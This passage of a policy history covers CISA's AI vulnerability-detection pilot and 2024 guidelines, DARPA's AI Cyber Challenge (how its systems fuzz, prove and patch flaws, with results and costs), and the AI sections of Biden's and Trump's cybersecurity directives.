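CISA also ran Homeland Security's pilot under section 4.3 of the order. CISA's public account of the pilot is a short fact sheet, *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*. From late 2023 to early 2024, the agency examined whether vulnerability detection products that use AI, including large language models, find vulnerabilities more effectively than products that don't.

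CISA limited the trial to a task with a clear, testable definition of accuracy and to tools that fit into a service it already offered. The team concentrated on newer types of product, such as those built on language models, and tested only products available by December 31, 2023. It tested them in security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment. Tests on a real network show whether a tool is useful in practice, but nobody has a complete list of the network's flaws, whereas testers can know in advance what there is to find in a controlled environment.

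CISA concluded that AI for finding vulnerabilities was, for the time being, best used to supplement and enhance existing tools rather than replace them. In some cases analysts needed substantial time to learn the new capabilities, while the improvement "may be negligible". The AI tools were also sometimes unpredictable in ways that were hard to troubleshoot.

These findings fit poorly with the 2016 hope that automation would provide strong security "at dramatically lower cost". An agency that keeps its old tools, also buys AI tools and trains its analysts to use them spends more, at least at first. Unpredictability also handicaps defenders more than attackers.

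The pilot's fact sheet names no products and gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the two kinds of tool differed or how many cases "some cases" covers. CISA tested commercial products from 2023 fitted into existing services, so the pilot doesn't show what a language model could do if specialists built a system around it to search source code for unknown flaws. CISA noted that AI tools were constantly improving and said it would keep testing them.

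The pilot as CISA described it also covered only finding vulnerabilities, although Biden had asked for AI that helps to find and fix them. Finding more vulnerabilities without fixing them faster mostly gives defenders a longer list of known flaws. CISA nevertheless counted the pilot as meeting its last one-time requirement under the order, and supplied the report for Homeland Security to deliver to the White House on July 26, 2024, the day it was due.

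### The April 2024 guidelines

During the pilot, CISA also analyzed AI's dangers to infrastructure. Agencies had submitted risk assessments for their sectors in January 2024, and CISA looked for risks common to those sectors, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. CISA led the drafting of the resulting guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators, which Homeland Security published on April 29. Easterly called them a "first-of-its-kind cross-sector analysis" of AI risks, SC Media reported.

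The guidelines sort the risks into three categories, which ClearanceJobs sets out in full. The examples here are hypothetical and concern a water utility:

- **Attacks using AI:** someone uses AI to plan, improve or scale up a physical or cyber attack, for instance by having a model write an exploit for the utility's control system.
- **Attacks on AI systems:** someone targets the AI that the infrastructure relies on, perhaps by feeding false readings to a program that looks for leaks.
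- **AI failures:** poor design or use of an AI tool causes a malfunction, such as a program that mistakes normal demand for a burst pipe and shuts off a pump.

Only attacks using AI make the attacker stronger. The other risks come from the owner's decision to adopt AI, including for defense. A program that detects intruders helps the utility, but intruders can also attack it, and it can fail on its own. A full comparison of AI's effects on attackers and defenders would subtract these risks from the defenders' gains. The guidelines couldn't include that comparison because the order had asked agencies about risks and the categories don't cover benefits. The guidelines therefore shouldn't be read as a finding that AI favors attackers.

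The guidelines also fit a little awkwardly with the roadmap, because CISA had argued that makers should carry the burden of security, yet it addressed the guidelines to the makers' customers. Owners were to set up an organization-wide approach to AI risk, identify where they used AI, measure the risks and act on them, following the "govern, map, measure, manage" scheme of NIST's risk framework. The two positions are compatible, since only a utility knows which pumps its software controls. Later that year, Homeland Security released a voluntary framework that used the same three categories and recommended actions to each group involved, not just owners, as described in Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

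### The archived roadmap and CISA 2030

CISA has since archived its *Roadmap for AI*, with a notice on the page that archived material is outdated and "may not reflect current policy or programs". The notice is undated, but the archived file's web address contains "2025-04", which suggests that the agency moved it around April 2025, roughly three months after Trump rescinded the order behind the roadmap. The period in the roadmap's title, 2023–2024, had already ended by then.

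JCDC.AI planned exercises on responding to AI incidents, followed by a playbook in late 2024. CISA eventually announced the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which covers how government, industry and foreign partners can share information about AI threats.

In 2024 CISA had doubted whether AI tools added much to detection, but by August 2026 it took their success at detection for granted and was worried about how to decide what to fix first. Speaking at the Black Hat security conference, acting director Nick Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization" because AI systems were finding vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and volume, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). CISA also recommended that organizations "automate prioritization wherever possible" to keep up with the reports.

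The roadmap's closest successor is *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, a ten-page strategy that the agency published on October 26, 2026. The strategy covers the whole agency, and AI is only a small part of it, as Geller (2026) points out in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*. The strategy's more direct predecessor is CISA's *FY2024-2026 Cybersecurity Strategic Plan*, published in 2023, which included an objective to understand and reduce the risks from "emergent technologies".

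Two passages in the new strategy recall the roadmap's aims. *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (Coker, 2026) reports that CISA intends to lead the assessment and rapid deployment of emerging technology for cybersecurity. *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) paraphrases the other passage, saying that CISA also plans to lead national work on securing new technologies, "including superintelligence and quantum computing". "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but here it may be the administration's word for AI in general. That October, Nextgov, which also covered the strategy in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), reported that the State Department had ordered "super intelligence" wording in all its official communications.

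In the foreword, Andersen wrote that there is "no guarantee that a strong defense will eliminate intrusions", and that CISA must be ready to detect intruders quickly, evict them and keep essential services running. He was writing about increasingly sophisticated adversaries in general, not about AI. But being ready to respond to intrusions makes the strategy less dependent on defenders finding and patching flaws before attackers exploit them, because detection and recovery still help after an attacker gets in.

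According to *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026), CISA is to begin reviewing its core services within 60 days, which gives it until December 25, 2026. It has also promised an approach to carrying out the strategy and measuring the outcomes within 180 days, or by late April 2027, and a progress report after a year.

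## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 CISA tested commercial AI products and concluded that they worked best alongside existing tools. During the same months DARPA was organizing a two-year contest for more ambitious programs, which it calls cyber reasoning systems. These find a vulnerability, prove that it is real and write the patch without human help. DARPA had already held one contest for such systems in 2016, before teams had large language models.

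### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

At DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, seven machines competed in Capture the Flag, a hacking game in which each side defends its own programs and tries to break into its opponents'. DARPA had hidden flaws in newly written software, so no team could have studied the code beforehand, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Each machine had to find the flaws, patch them within seconds and look for weaknesses in its opponents. Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

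Mike Walker, who ran the program for DARPA, said that night that it had proved "machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible". He was confident it would hasten the day when attackers lost "the inherent advantage they enjoy today". By the next morning he was more cautious. DARPA (2016) quoted him as saying that defenders might eventually get "a fair fight" if automation could cancel out the advantages built into attacking. The program page, DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, also says such technology may someday overturn an "attacker-dominated status quo". So DARPA thought in 2016 that attackers were ahead and that automation would eventually help defenders catch up.

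The contest is good evidence that a machine can patch unfamiliar code quickly. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because every machine did both jobs. The software was also unusually simple, running on an operating system built for the contest with only seven system calls (the requests a program can make of the system), while an ordinary operating system has hundreds. In a 2017 post to the security mailing list Dailydave, Chris recalled that the machines proved vulnerabilities in 20 of the challenges, mostly stack overflows, one of the oldest kinds of memory error.

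Mayhem then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking convention. Walker expected it to finish last, and it did, although it was ahead of some human teams for part of the game.

### DARPA's reasons for a second contest

DARPA and the White House announced the AI Cyber Challenge on August 9, 2023, at the Black Hat security conference. DARPA (2023) argued that as more of daily life depends on software, it creates "an expanding attack surface for malicious actors", and that defenders lack tools that can secure systems at scale. Open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse, is part of roughly 80 percent of modern software stacks, and volunteers often write it. Andrew Carney, who later ran the contest, told SIGNAL Media (*AI Cyber Challenge Prepares for Final Battle*) that some highly critical projects depend on one unpaid maintainer who also has a normal job.

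According to SC Media's *DARPA sponsors competition for AI innovation and cybersecurity*, Perri Adams, the first program manager, told the Black Hat audience that cybersecurity is "always a race between offense and defense" but that there was a promising path to keep defenses "one step ahead". She hoped for more than the fair fight Walker had described, but she also said there was no silver bullet, and in DARPA's announcement she added the condition that people use the technology responsibly.

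DARPA's more specific argument was about patching. Researchers had been automating the search for flaws for years, but writing a good patch still took an expert. In the podcast DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), the agency's director, Stephen Winchell, called the state of the world's software a problem "beyond human scale", and Carney said that "patching is where we really change the game". They hoped AI could write patches about as fast as tools find flaws.

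Nobody knew in 2023 whether that would work. Adams told Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2023* (2023) that language models could find some vulnerabilities but also raised many false alarms. She expected contestants to combine them with program analysis, the older set of techniques for examining code automatically. (She was also starting INGOTS, a separate three-year program to help developers pick out the severe flaws that hackers chain together.)

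The White House offered almost $20 million in prizes, plus $7 million to help small businesses compete, in *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (2023). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would lend their models and expertise. The White House also promised that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an adviser to the contest, would help ensure that the winning code was "put to use right away". In March 2024 the government's health research agency, ARPA-H, joined and committed $20 million for prizes and later deployment, according to its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. By August 2024 the planned prizes had reached $29.5 million.

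### How a cyber reasoning system works

The fullest account of the finalists' systems is *SoK*, a 2026 analysis of their code and the competition's database. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge" and appears in the titles of several computer security surveys, including the one cited earlier on open-weight models. Its authors include Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team, and members of two other finalist teams, so they know the systems well but have a stake in how they are judged.

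Suppose an image viewer reads in a file's header that the picture is 100 bytes long and reserves that much memory. The file actually holds 5,000 bytes, and the program copies them all. The extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses them carefully may be able to run commands on the machine.

A cyber reasoning system usually starts looking for this flaw by fuzzing. It runs the program on huge numbers of slightly altered files, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code, and alters those further until the program crashes. Many memory errors don't cause a crash, so the system builds the program with a sanitizer, extra code that stops the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. The fuzzer also needs a harness, a small program that passes each input to the code being tested.

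Fuzzing works badly when the input has to follow strict rules. A random change to a compressed file, for example, almost always makes it invalid, so the program rejects it before reaching the flaw. A language model can read the code, infer the format and write a short Python script that produces a valid file. In most finalists' systems, models also searched the code for suspicious passages and tried to build an input that would trigger a crash in each. Inputs that failed to cause a crash were often still useful, because a fuzzer can start from an input that is nearly right.

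An input that reliably makes the program crash is a proof of vulnerability. Anyone can rerun it to confirm that the flaw is real and not just a model's guess. But it isn't an exploit, because the attacker in the example would still have to work out which of the extra bytes give control of the machine. DARPA didn't ask contestants to do that.

The system then gives a language model the crash report and the relevant code. The model looks for the cause (here, a missing check of the file's length against the length given in its header) and writes a change. The system rebuilds the program, runs the proof again to see whether the crash is gone, and runs the project's own tests to see whether everything else still works. If one of these checks fails, the model gets the result and tries again.

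### How the points worked

In the final, a proof of a flaw earned one or two points and a patch earned three to six, depending on how quickly the team submitted it. Teams could also earn up to one point for judging whether an alert from an automated code scanner was correct. Organizers sent out 13 alerts, five of them false. A team could gain up to seven points by linking the proof, patch and alert for the same flaw, or lose up to seven by linking them wrongly.

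Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score for the whole challenge. The reduction was negligible if 90 percent of the team's submissions were right, 6 percent if half were, and 13 percent if 40 percent were. Jeff Diecks of OpenSSF explained in the foundation's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that it had pressed for scoring that discouraged systems from burdening the people who maintain open-source projects.

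DARPA also changed how it judged patches. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself. In the final, organizers tested each patch against every team's proofs. This gave credit to systems that were better at repair than at discovery, and made it harder for a patch to pass if it blocked only one crashing input.

### The semifinal and final results

For the semifinal in August 2024, organizers planted flaws in copies of five real projects, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite. Forty-two teams entered, and the best seven each received $2 million and a year to improve their systems. In the final, those systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention on 53 challenges, which together contained 54 million lines of code. Some challenges covered an entire project, and others only a recent change to it.

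| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws planted | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws, by DARPA's count | 1 found | 18 found, 11 patched |

The totals combine all the teams' successes, so a user who runs one of the systems should expect less. Differences between the two rounds' results also don't reflect progress in AI alone, because semifinalists had four hours and $100 per challenge, whereas each finalist had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. Still, Carney said that DARPA "didn't know if our hypothesis would be proven" (DARPA, 2024), and the semifinal alone showed that AI systems could both find and patch flaws.

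Many news stories about the final give lower percentages because DARPA first announced that it had planted 70 flaws. CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, for example, reports that teams found 77 percent (54) and patched 61 percent (43). The competition's administrator later corrected the 70 to 63, according to an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), but the numbers found and patched stayed the same. Teams patched 68 percent of all the planted flaws and 80 percent of those they identified, though the corrected announcement describes the 68 percent as a share "of the vulnerabilities identified". DARPA didn't explain the original error, which may have to do with five challenges that had no harness and went unscored.

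Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gives $152 as the average cost to find and patch a vulnerability. But Carney's award ceremony slides, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, give it as the cost of each success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a set of linked findings. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, less than a quarter of it on language models. At $152 each, that would pay for about 2,400 successes, many times the number of flaws, so most successes must have repeated work on a flaw that some team had already handled.

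The $359,000 works out to about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws that teams patched, 43 planted and 11 real. A single team would pay less per flaw, since the seven teams were duplicating one another's work. Even $6,600 is well within the range of bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. DARPA says these run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The count of real flaws is also less settled than DARPA's 18 suggests. *SoK* lists 25, of which teams patched 12. According to Woeste in *Hack to the Future*, the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues, but some of them didn't matter for security. The Apache POI document library project, for instance, warns users to expect any kind of error when they process files, so it doesn't count such errors as vulnerabilities. Maintainers had already fixed other issues among the 27. All 11 patches for real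 flaws in DARPA's count were for Java code. The teams patched none of the six flaws, out of the 18, that were in C, which lacks Java's built-in protection against memory errors.

### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, scored 392.8 points and won $4 million. The New York security firm Trail of Bits came second with 219.4, and the security company Theori came third with 210.7.

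Reliability accounts for much of the gap. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third of the final's seven phases and Theori's after the fourth, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring to the end. The system from another finalist, Lacrosse, generated more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. The team 42-b3yond-6ug scored only 14.2 points for patches because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted them. Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions and missed second place.

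*SoK* reports tests of much simpler tools on the same challenges, run to gauge how hard the flaws were. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Claude Code, a general coding assistant using a language model from early 2025, correctly patched 33 when given a proof of each flaw. Both tools ran under ideal conditions, without having to choose where to look or share computers among dozens of tasks. Even so, *SoK* concludes that a system reliably applying only such basic techniques would have placed in the top three.

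The language models did help. The teams' systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. Some lay behind URL encoding, compression or a pattern that the input had to match, which random changes rarely get past. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges where the system examined a recent change instead of a whole project, which narrowed the search.

Ordinary engineering problems caused the teams to miss other flaws that the plain fuzzer could find. Building the network analyzer Wireshark produced 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, which could fill a machine's disk. One flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each proof once discarded the correct answer.

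### Patches that passed the tests and were wrong

A patch can be bad even if it stops the crash and passes every test. In the same experiments with simpler tools, two people reviewed each patch that had passed the automatic checks. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38 percent) and 26 of the 57 from a small agent specialized in patching (46 percent).

Some patches treated the symptom and left the cause in place. For example, where a program could get stuck in an endless loop, a model might cap the number of repetitions. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw and missed another. One patch made an image library produce wrong colors at the edges of pictures, which the project's tests didn't check. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program would slowly leak it.

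Among the finalists, 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, as were 79 percent of Trail of Bits'. The rate was 32 percent for Theori and 23 percent for the team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, mostly because each submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. Shellphish's patches were all correct. Its system fuzzed each patched program for another five minutes to see whether it would still crash, but it also filtered strictly and submitted comparatively few patches.

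These errors matter for DARPA's hope that AI would remove the bottleneck in patching. In the experiments with simpler tools, the language models cost $341 in total, and checking their patches by hand took two person-weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is about 44 minutes for each of the 110 patches, which is almost exactly the average time the finalists' systems took to produce one. If maintainers have to review AI-written patches this carefully, much of the expert work remains. If they skip the review, they may ship a patch that leaves the flaw in place.

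### Using the systems on real software

After the final, DARPA and the health agency offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real-world software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the time the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and the government had paid out $830,000. The average reward of $10,000 per vulnerability suggests what DARPA was willing to pay to get the systems out of the laboratory, but it doesn't measure the cost of finding a flaw.

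Maintainers had reason to be wary. According to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had ended its bug bounty because it received so many unconfirmed AI-written reports. Maintainers of the video software FFmpeg had criticized Google for sending valid reports without patches. Their complaint supports DARPA's view that finding flaws without fixing them leaves the hard part to volunteers.

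Maintainers had mixed reactions to the teams. Diecks said the maintainers of the printing software CUPS were very appreciative of the bug reports, patches and extra harnesses. But maintainers of some other projects found it too aggressive when a team introduced itself by submitting an AI-written patch directly for inclusion in the code. At a meeting OpenSSF hosted, participants suggested that teams first report the problem and how they found it, and attach the patch for the maintainer to consider.

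Repairs still lag behind discoveries. FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team, used its fuzzing system on other projects after the contest and counts 62 vulnerabilities discovered, 43 confirmed by maintainers and 36 patched. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta found 25 in a separate effort, of which maintainers had fixed nine and were working on eight more. These numbers are respectable for volunteer projects, but much still depends on the maintainers after a system has written its patch.

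DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems' code, and they did, but more than half a year later Chin and colleagues found the systems still "largely unusable outside their original teams." The teams had built them for the contest's cloud environment, which no longer existed. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, though Trail of Bits had released a version of its own system that runs on a laptop. It was also hard to combine one team's fuzzer with another's patcher.

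Chin and colleagues, several of them from Team Atlanta, wrote a common framework to solve this, moved the winning system onto it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. OpenSSF adopted the framework in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*), almost eight months after the final and later than the White House's "right away" had implied.

Companies that run critical infrastructure were slower still. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some didn't understand how the systems would work in their environment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits had more success in a project with the Department of Health and Human Services, which has fixed many flaws in medical devices.

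### The attackers' copy

Winchell said in August 2025 that the systems would give defenders "a much-needed edge". But DARPA released them to everyone, so an attacker can use them to find flaws and ignore the patches. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the tools also create a potential advantage for attackers who get the same data.

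Carney had dismissed this worry in his interview with SIGNAL Media before the final. He cited a study of nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, of which the most active ransomware groups had exploited only four. "The availability of vulnerabilities is not the limiting factor for our adversaries," he said, whereas defenders put tremendous effort into analyzing and patching software. If attackers already have more flaws than they can use, a tool that finds more mainly helps the people who write patches.

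This argument is reasonable for ransomware gangs, which need only a few dependable ways in, but weaker for intelligence services, which value flaws nobody else has found. Mandiant's finding that attackers now strike before the patch on average is also some evidence against it, since it shows that attackers do use unknown flaws. The gangs may also have used only four because turning a flaw into a working exploit is hard.

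In August 2025, the difficulty of writing exploits favored defenders. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits told Air & Space Forces Magazine that language models were good at writing patches but much less skilled at writing exploits. Models, including Kimi K3, have since improved at writing exploits. An attacker could now use one of the released systems to find and prove a flaw, then give the proof to a newer model to write the exploit, a step DARPA left out of the challenge.

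By NTIA's test of marginal risk, DARPA should answer only for what the release lets attackers do that they couldn't do before. Free fuzzers already found more than half of the planted flaws, and the systems were as awkward for attackers to set up as for anyone else, although a foreign intelligence service, unlike a volunteer maintainer, can afford the engineers. On balance, the decision to release looks defensible. The claim that the systems give defenders an edge has weaker support, because DARPA never compared what defenders gained with what attackers gained. The 2016 contest at least had machines attack one another. The 2025 contest involved no attacks, and *SoK* suggests that future contests might let systems attack their competitors' patches.

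DARPA also stopped measuring once a patch passed its tests, long before vulnerable systems would have it installed. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, said at the award ceremony that patching a vulnerability takes an average of 491 days in health care, compared with 60 to 90 in most other industries, CyberScoop reported. If an AI system cut the time to write a patch from two weeks to 45 minutes, a hospital that takes well over a year to install it would barely benefit. If AI also tripled the number of patches, the hospital's staff would have three times as many to install.

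Carney has two partial answers. First, the systems can check patches as well as write them, which is useful to operators who hesitate to install anything untested on highly customized equipment. Second, he told reporters before the award ceremony that he hoped developers would build the technology into their work, so that it hardened code "during the development stage". Flaws removed that early would avoid the hospital's 491-day delay.

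The final partly supports this second answer, since the systems did much of their best work on recent changes to a project, which is what a developer would ask them to check. Checking recent changes doesn't help with the old code that hospitals and power companies already run, which Winchell called the "ancient digital scaffolding" that holds everything up.

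## From Biden to Trump: what three directives of 2024 and 2025 kept and cut

In his last three months in office, President Biden signed two more directives on AI and cybersecurity. The first, a memorandum of October 24, 2024, ordered tests of how much AI models could help attackers. The second, Executive Order 14144 of January 16, 2025, was mostly about helping defenders. One of its provisions called for a trial in the energy industry to follow DARPA's contest. President Trump removed that trial and several other AI programs on June 6, 2025, through Executive Order 14306. He left the memorandum in force for another year.

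### Testing models for offensive ability

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, was the first national security memorandum on AI, according to R Street, a Washington think tank. Biden had promised it in Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report the results of their own tests. The memorandum directed the government to do some of the testing itself, at two levels of secrecy.

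The AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department would run the unclassified tests, and had 180 days to test at least two frontier models, the most capable at the time, before their release. Testers were to assess whether a model could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The institute would share its findings with the developer and suggest fixes before release. All of this was "subject to private sector cooperation", and the institute had no power to delay a model. It also had to advise developers on how to measure a model's ability to automate offensive operations, and report to the president every year on its findings and whether its methods were adequate.

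Biden assigned the classified cyber tests to the NSA, whose AI Security Center had 120 days to develop a way to test quickly and systematically how well models could "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats". He didn't explain why cyber needed a secret set of tests. The likely reason is that the NSA can't put what it knows about real intrusions, including its own, into a test that a civilian institute runs openly.

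The directive's next sentence requires only that the tests assess how far AI systems, "if misused, could accelerate offensive cyber operations". Read literally, the word "detect" in that list would also have required the NSA to measure how a model helps defenders, since detecting threats is their job. A high score on the required tests shows that a model helps attackers. To find out whether it helps them more than it helps defenders, the NSA would also have to test how well the same model finds and fixes flaws.

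Biden gave the Energy Department stricter instructions on nuclear and radiological risks than he gave the NSA on cyber risks. The department had to finish evaluating a frontier model within 180 days and send the president an assessment at least once a year. The NSA had no deadline for its first cyber test. It had to share any results with the institute within 30 days, but otherwise only had to report on its activities in general terms once a year.

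Seven months before the memorandum, Treasury had predicted that attackers would benefit first. Biden ordered measurements in the memorandum's cyber provisions without making such a prediction. He left office before the deadlines, which were February 21, 2025, for the NSA's testing capability and April 22 for the institute's tests of its first two models. The institute did form a task force to carry out the memorandum on November 20, 2024, while Biden was still in office, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The first members of the task force, called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), included the NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories.

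### Biden's last order on cybersecurity

Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), is mostly about software suppliers, encryption and federal networks. Section 6, on AI, opens with the claim that AI "has the potential to transform cyber defense" by rapidly identifying new vulnerabilities, detecting threats on a larger scale and automating defense. Biden added that the government "must accelerate the development and deployment of AI", explore its use in protecting critical infrastructure, and speed up research.

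Biden's most specific instruction was for an energy pilot. Within 180 days of the end of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the Energy Department, working with DARPA and Homeland Security, was to start testing AI for defending energy infrastructure. It could involve private companies and would have to assess the trial afterwards. Biden suggested trying AI for finding vulnerabilities, managing patches automatically, and spotting malicious activity. He included operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as the flow of gas or electricity. Participants in the 2019 workshop had worried that an automated defense might do damage there. DARPA's contest ended in August 2025, so the pilot would have begun by about February 2026.

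In a single sentence, Biden's order required the Secretary of Defense to establish "a program to use advanced AI models for cyber defense" by October 13, 2025. The order gave no budget or measure of success for the program. It also exempted national security systems from this part of its requirements, which leaves it unclear which military networks the program would have defended.

Four civilian agencies had until June 15, 2025 to put research money into large labeled datasets. These are collections of, say, network traffic in which someone has marked the malicious items, so that a program can learn to recognize them. The agencies also had to open their existing datasets to academic researchers as far as security and business confidentiality allowed, and give priority to research on four topics:

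- how people and AI can work together to analyze attacks;
- the security of AI coding assistants and of the code they write;
- how to design secure AI systems;
- how to prevent, and recover from, cyber incidents that involve AI systems.

Finally, the Defense and Homeland Security Departments and the Director of National Intelligence had to bring flaws in AI software into their normal handling of vulnerabilities. This included tracking incidents and sharing indicators of compromise, the traces defenders use to recognize an intrusion.

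Section 6 is titled "Promoting Security with and in Artificial Intelligence". The pilot, the Defense Department program, the datasets and the first research topic are about using AI for security, and the rest is about weaknesses in AI systems themselves. The section has no provision on attackers who use AI, although Biden had ordered the NSA to measure that danger twelve weeks earlier. He treated the same ability as a hazard in one place and a tool in another, as he had in Executive Order 14110.

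### The two AI sections compared

Trump amended Executive Order 14144 rather than revoking it. He kept most of its text and made line edits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025). But he replaced the whole AI section with a shorter one, which appears in the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025).

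| Subject | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | May transform defense by finding "new vulnerabilities", widening threat detection and automating defense | The same sentence without "new" | Kept |
| The government's part | It "must accelerate" AI development, deployment and research | Nothing | Cut |
| Energy-sector pilot | Launch within 180 days of the end of DARPA's contest, then assess | Nothing | Cut |
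| Defense Department program | Establish by October 13, 2025 | Nothing | Cut |
| New labeled datasets | Four agencies prioritize funding by June 15, 2025 | Nothing | Cut |
| Existing datasets | The same agencies open them to academic researchers by June 15, 2025 | The same duty, by November 1, 2025 | Kept, with a later date |
| Research | Four priority topics | Nothing | Cut |
| Flaws in AI software | Defense, Homeland Security and intelligence officials add them to existing processes by June 15, 2025, in coordination with the budget office | The same duty, by November 1, 2025, with the White House science and cyber offices also coordinating | Kept, with a later date |

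Both of the AI duties in Trump's order came from Biden's version, which is easy to miss in accounts of the order. The law firm Goodwin's *The Devil's in the Details* (2025) says in its subtitle that the order revealed the administration's "Focus on AI-Cyber Convergence", but the order added no AI duties. Starks, reporting for CyberScoop that June, came closer in writing that Trump had narrowed the focus to academic access to datasets, but left out the duty on AI software flaws. *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, lists both duties as retained.

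Trump kept the two instructions that agencies could follow by sharing or adjusting something they already had. Agencies must share "existing" datasets and add AI flaws to "existing" processes. He cut every instruction to start a program or prioritize something in funding or research. The Congressional Research Service summarizes the result as limiting agencies' AI work to "improvements of cybersecurity automation". This seems slightly inaccurate, because automation appears only in the opening sentence and neither remaining duty requires any.

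### What continued and what changed

The opening sentence is the best evidence of continuity. Trump's drafters wrote out a replacement section rather than making line edits, and they removed one word from the sentence, so they had presumably read it and were content to keep the rest. Both presidents therefore said that AI could transform cyber defense, without saying when. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also found continuity in the "core messaging and mission" of the two orders as a whole.

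Trump deleted "new" before "vulnerabilities" and "novel" from a passage about CISA's search for "novel cyber threats". The order doesn't explain either deletion. If the deletions have any effect, they broaden the text to include known flaws that defenders haven't fixed. That is reasonable, since finding an old flaw on a forgotten server can be as useful as finding a zero-day.

The condition attached to the prediction changed more. Biden's version followed the prediction with a statement of what the government must do, then set out programs for doing it. Trump's version leaves this out and lists only two routine duties. Trump also replaced the order's opening statement of policy. Biden's statement called the use of emerging technologies for cybersecurity "especially critical", along with holding software suppliers accountable and securing federal communications. Trump's statement lists the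 main foreign threats and the infrastructure to defend, but has no equivalent passage on new technology.

The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a broader shift, in which Trump was passing to industry, or dropping, cybersecurity responsibilities that earlier administrations had gathered at the federal level. On AI he mostly dropped them. For example, he didn't ask power companies to run the pilot themselves. But he kept some direction from the White House and added two of its offices to the coordination of AI software flaws.

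### The White House's explanation

The White House gave its reasons for the order in a fact sheet on the day of the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025). It said the order refocused AI cybersecurity work "towards identifying and managing vulnerabilities, rather than censorship".

It is unclear what this refers to. Nothing in Biden's section 6 concerns speech, and the programs Trump cut mostly dealt with finding and managing vulnerabilities. The October memorandum mentions freedom of expression, but as a right that safety tests should protect, and Trump didn't change the memorandum that day.

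The AI cuts better fit the fact sheet's complaint that Biden was "micromanaging technical cybersecurity decisions better handled at the department and agency level", where officials could weigh them against other uses of their budgets. The White House also objected to "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", but that complaint concerned rules for software suppliers. Nextgov's *Trump cyber executive order aims to amend 'problematic' parts of Biden, Obama* (2025) described the order's targets as mandates "seen as overly prescriptive or ideological".

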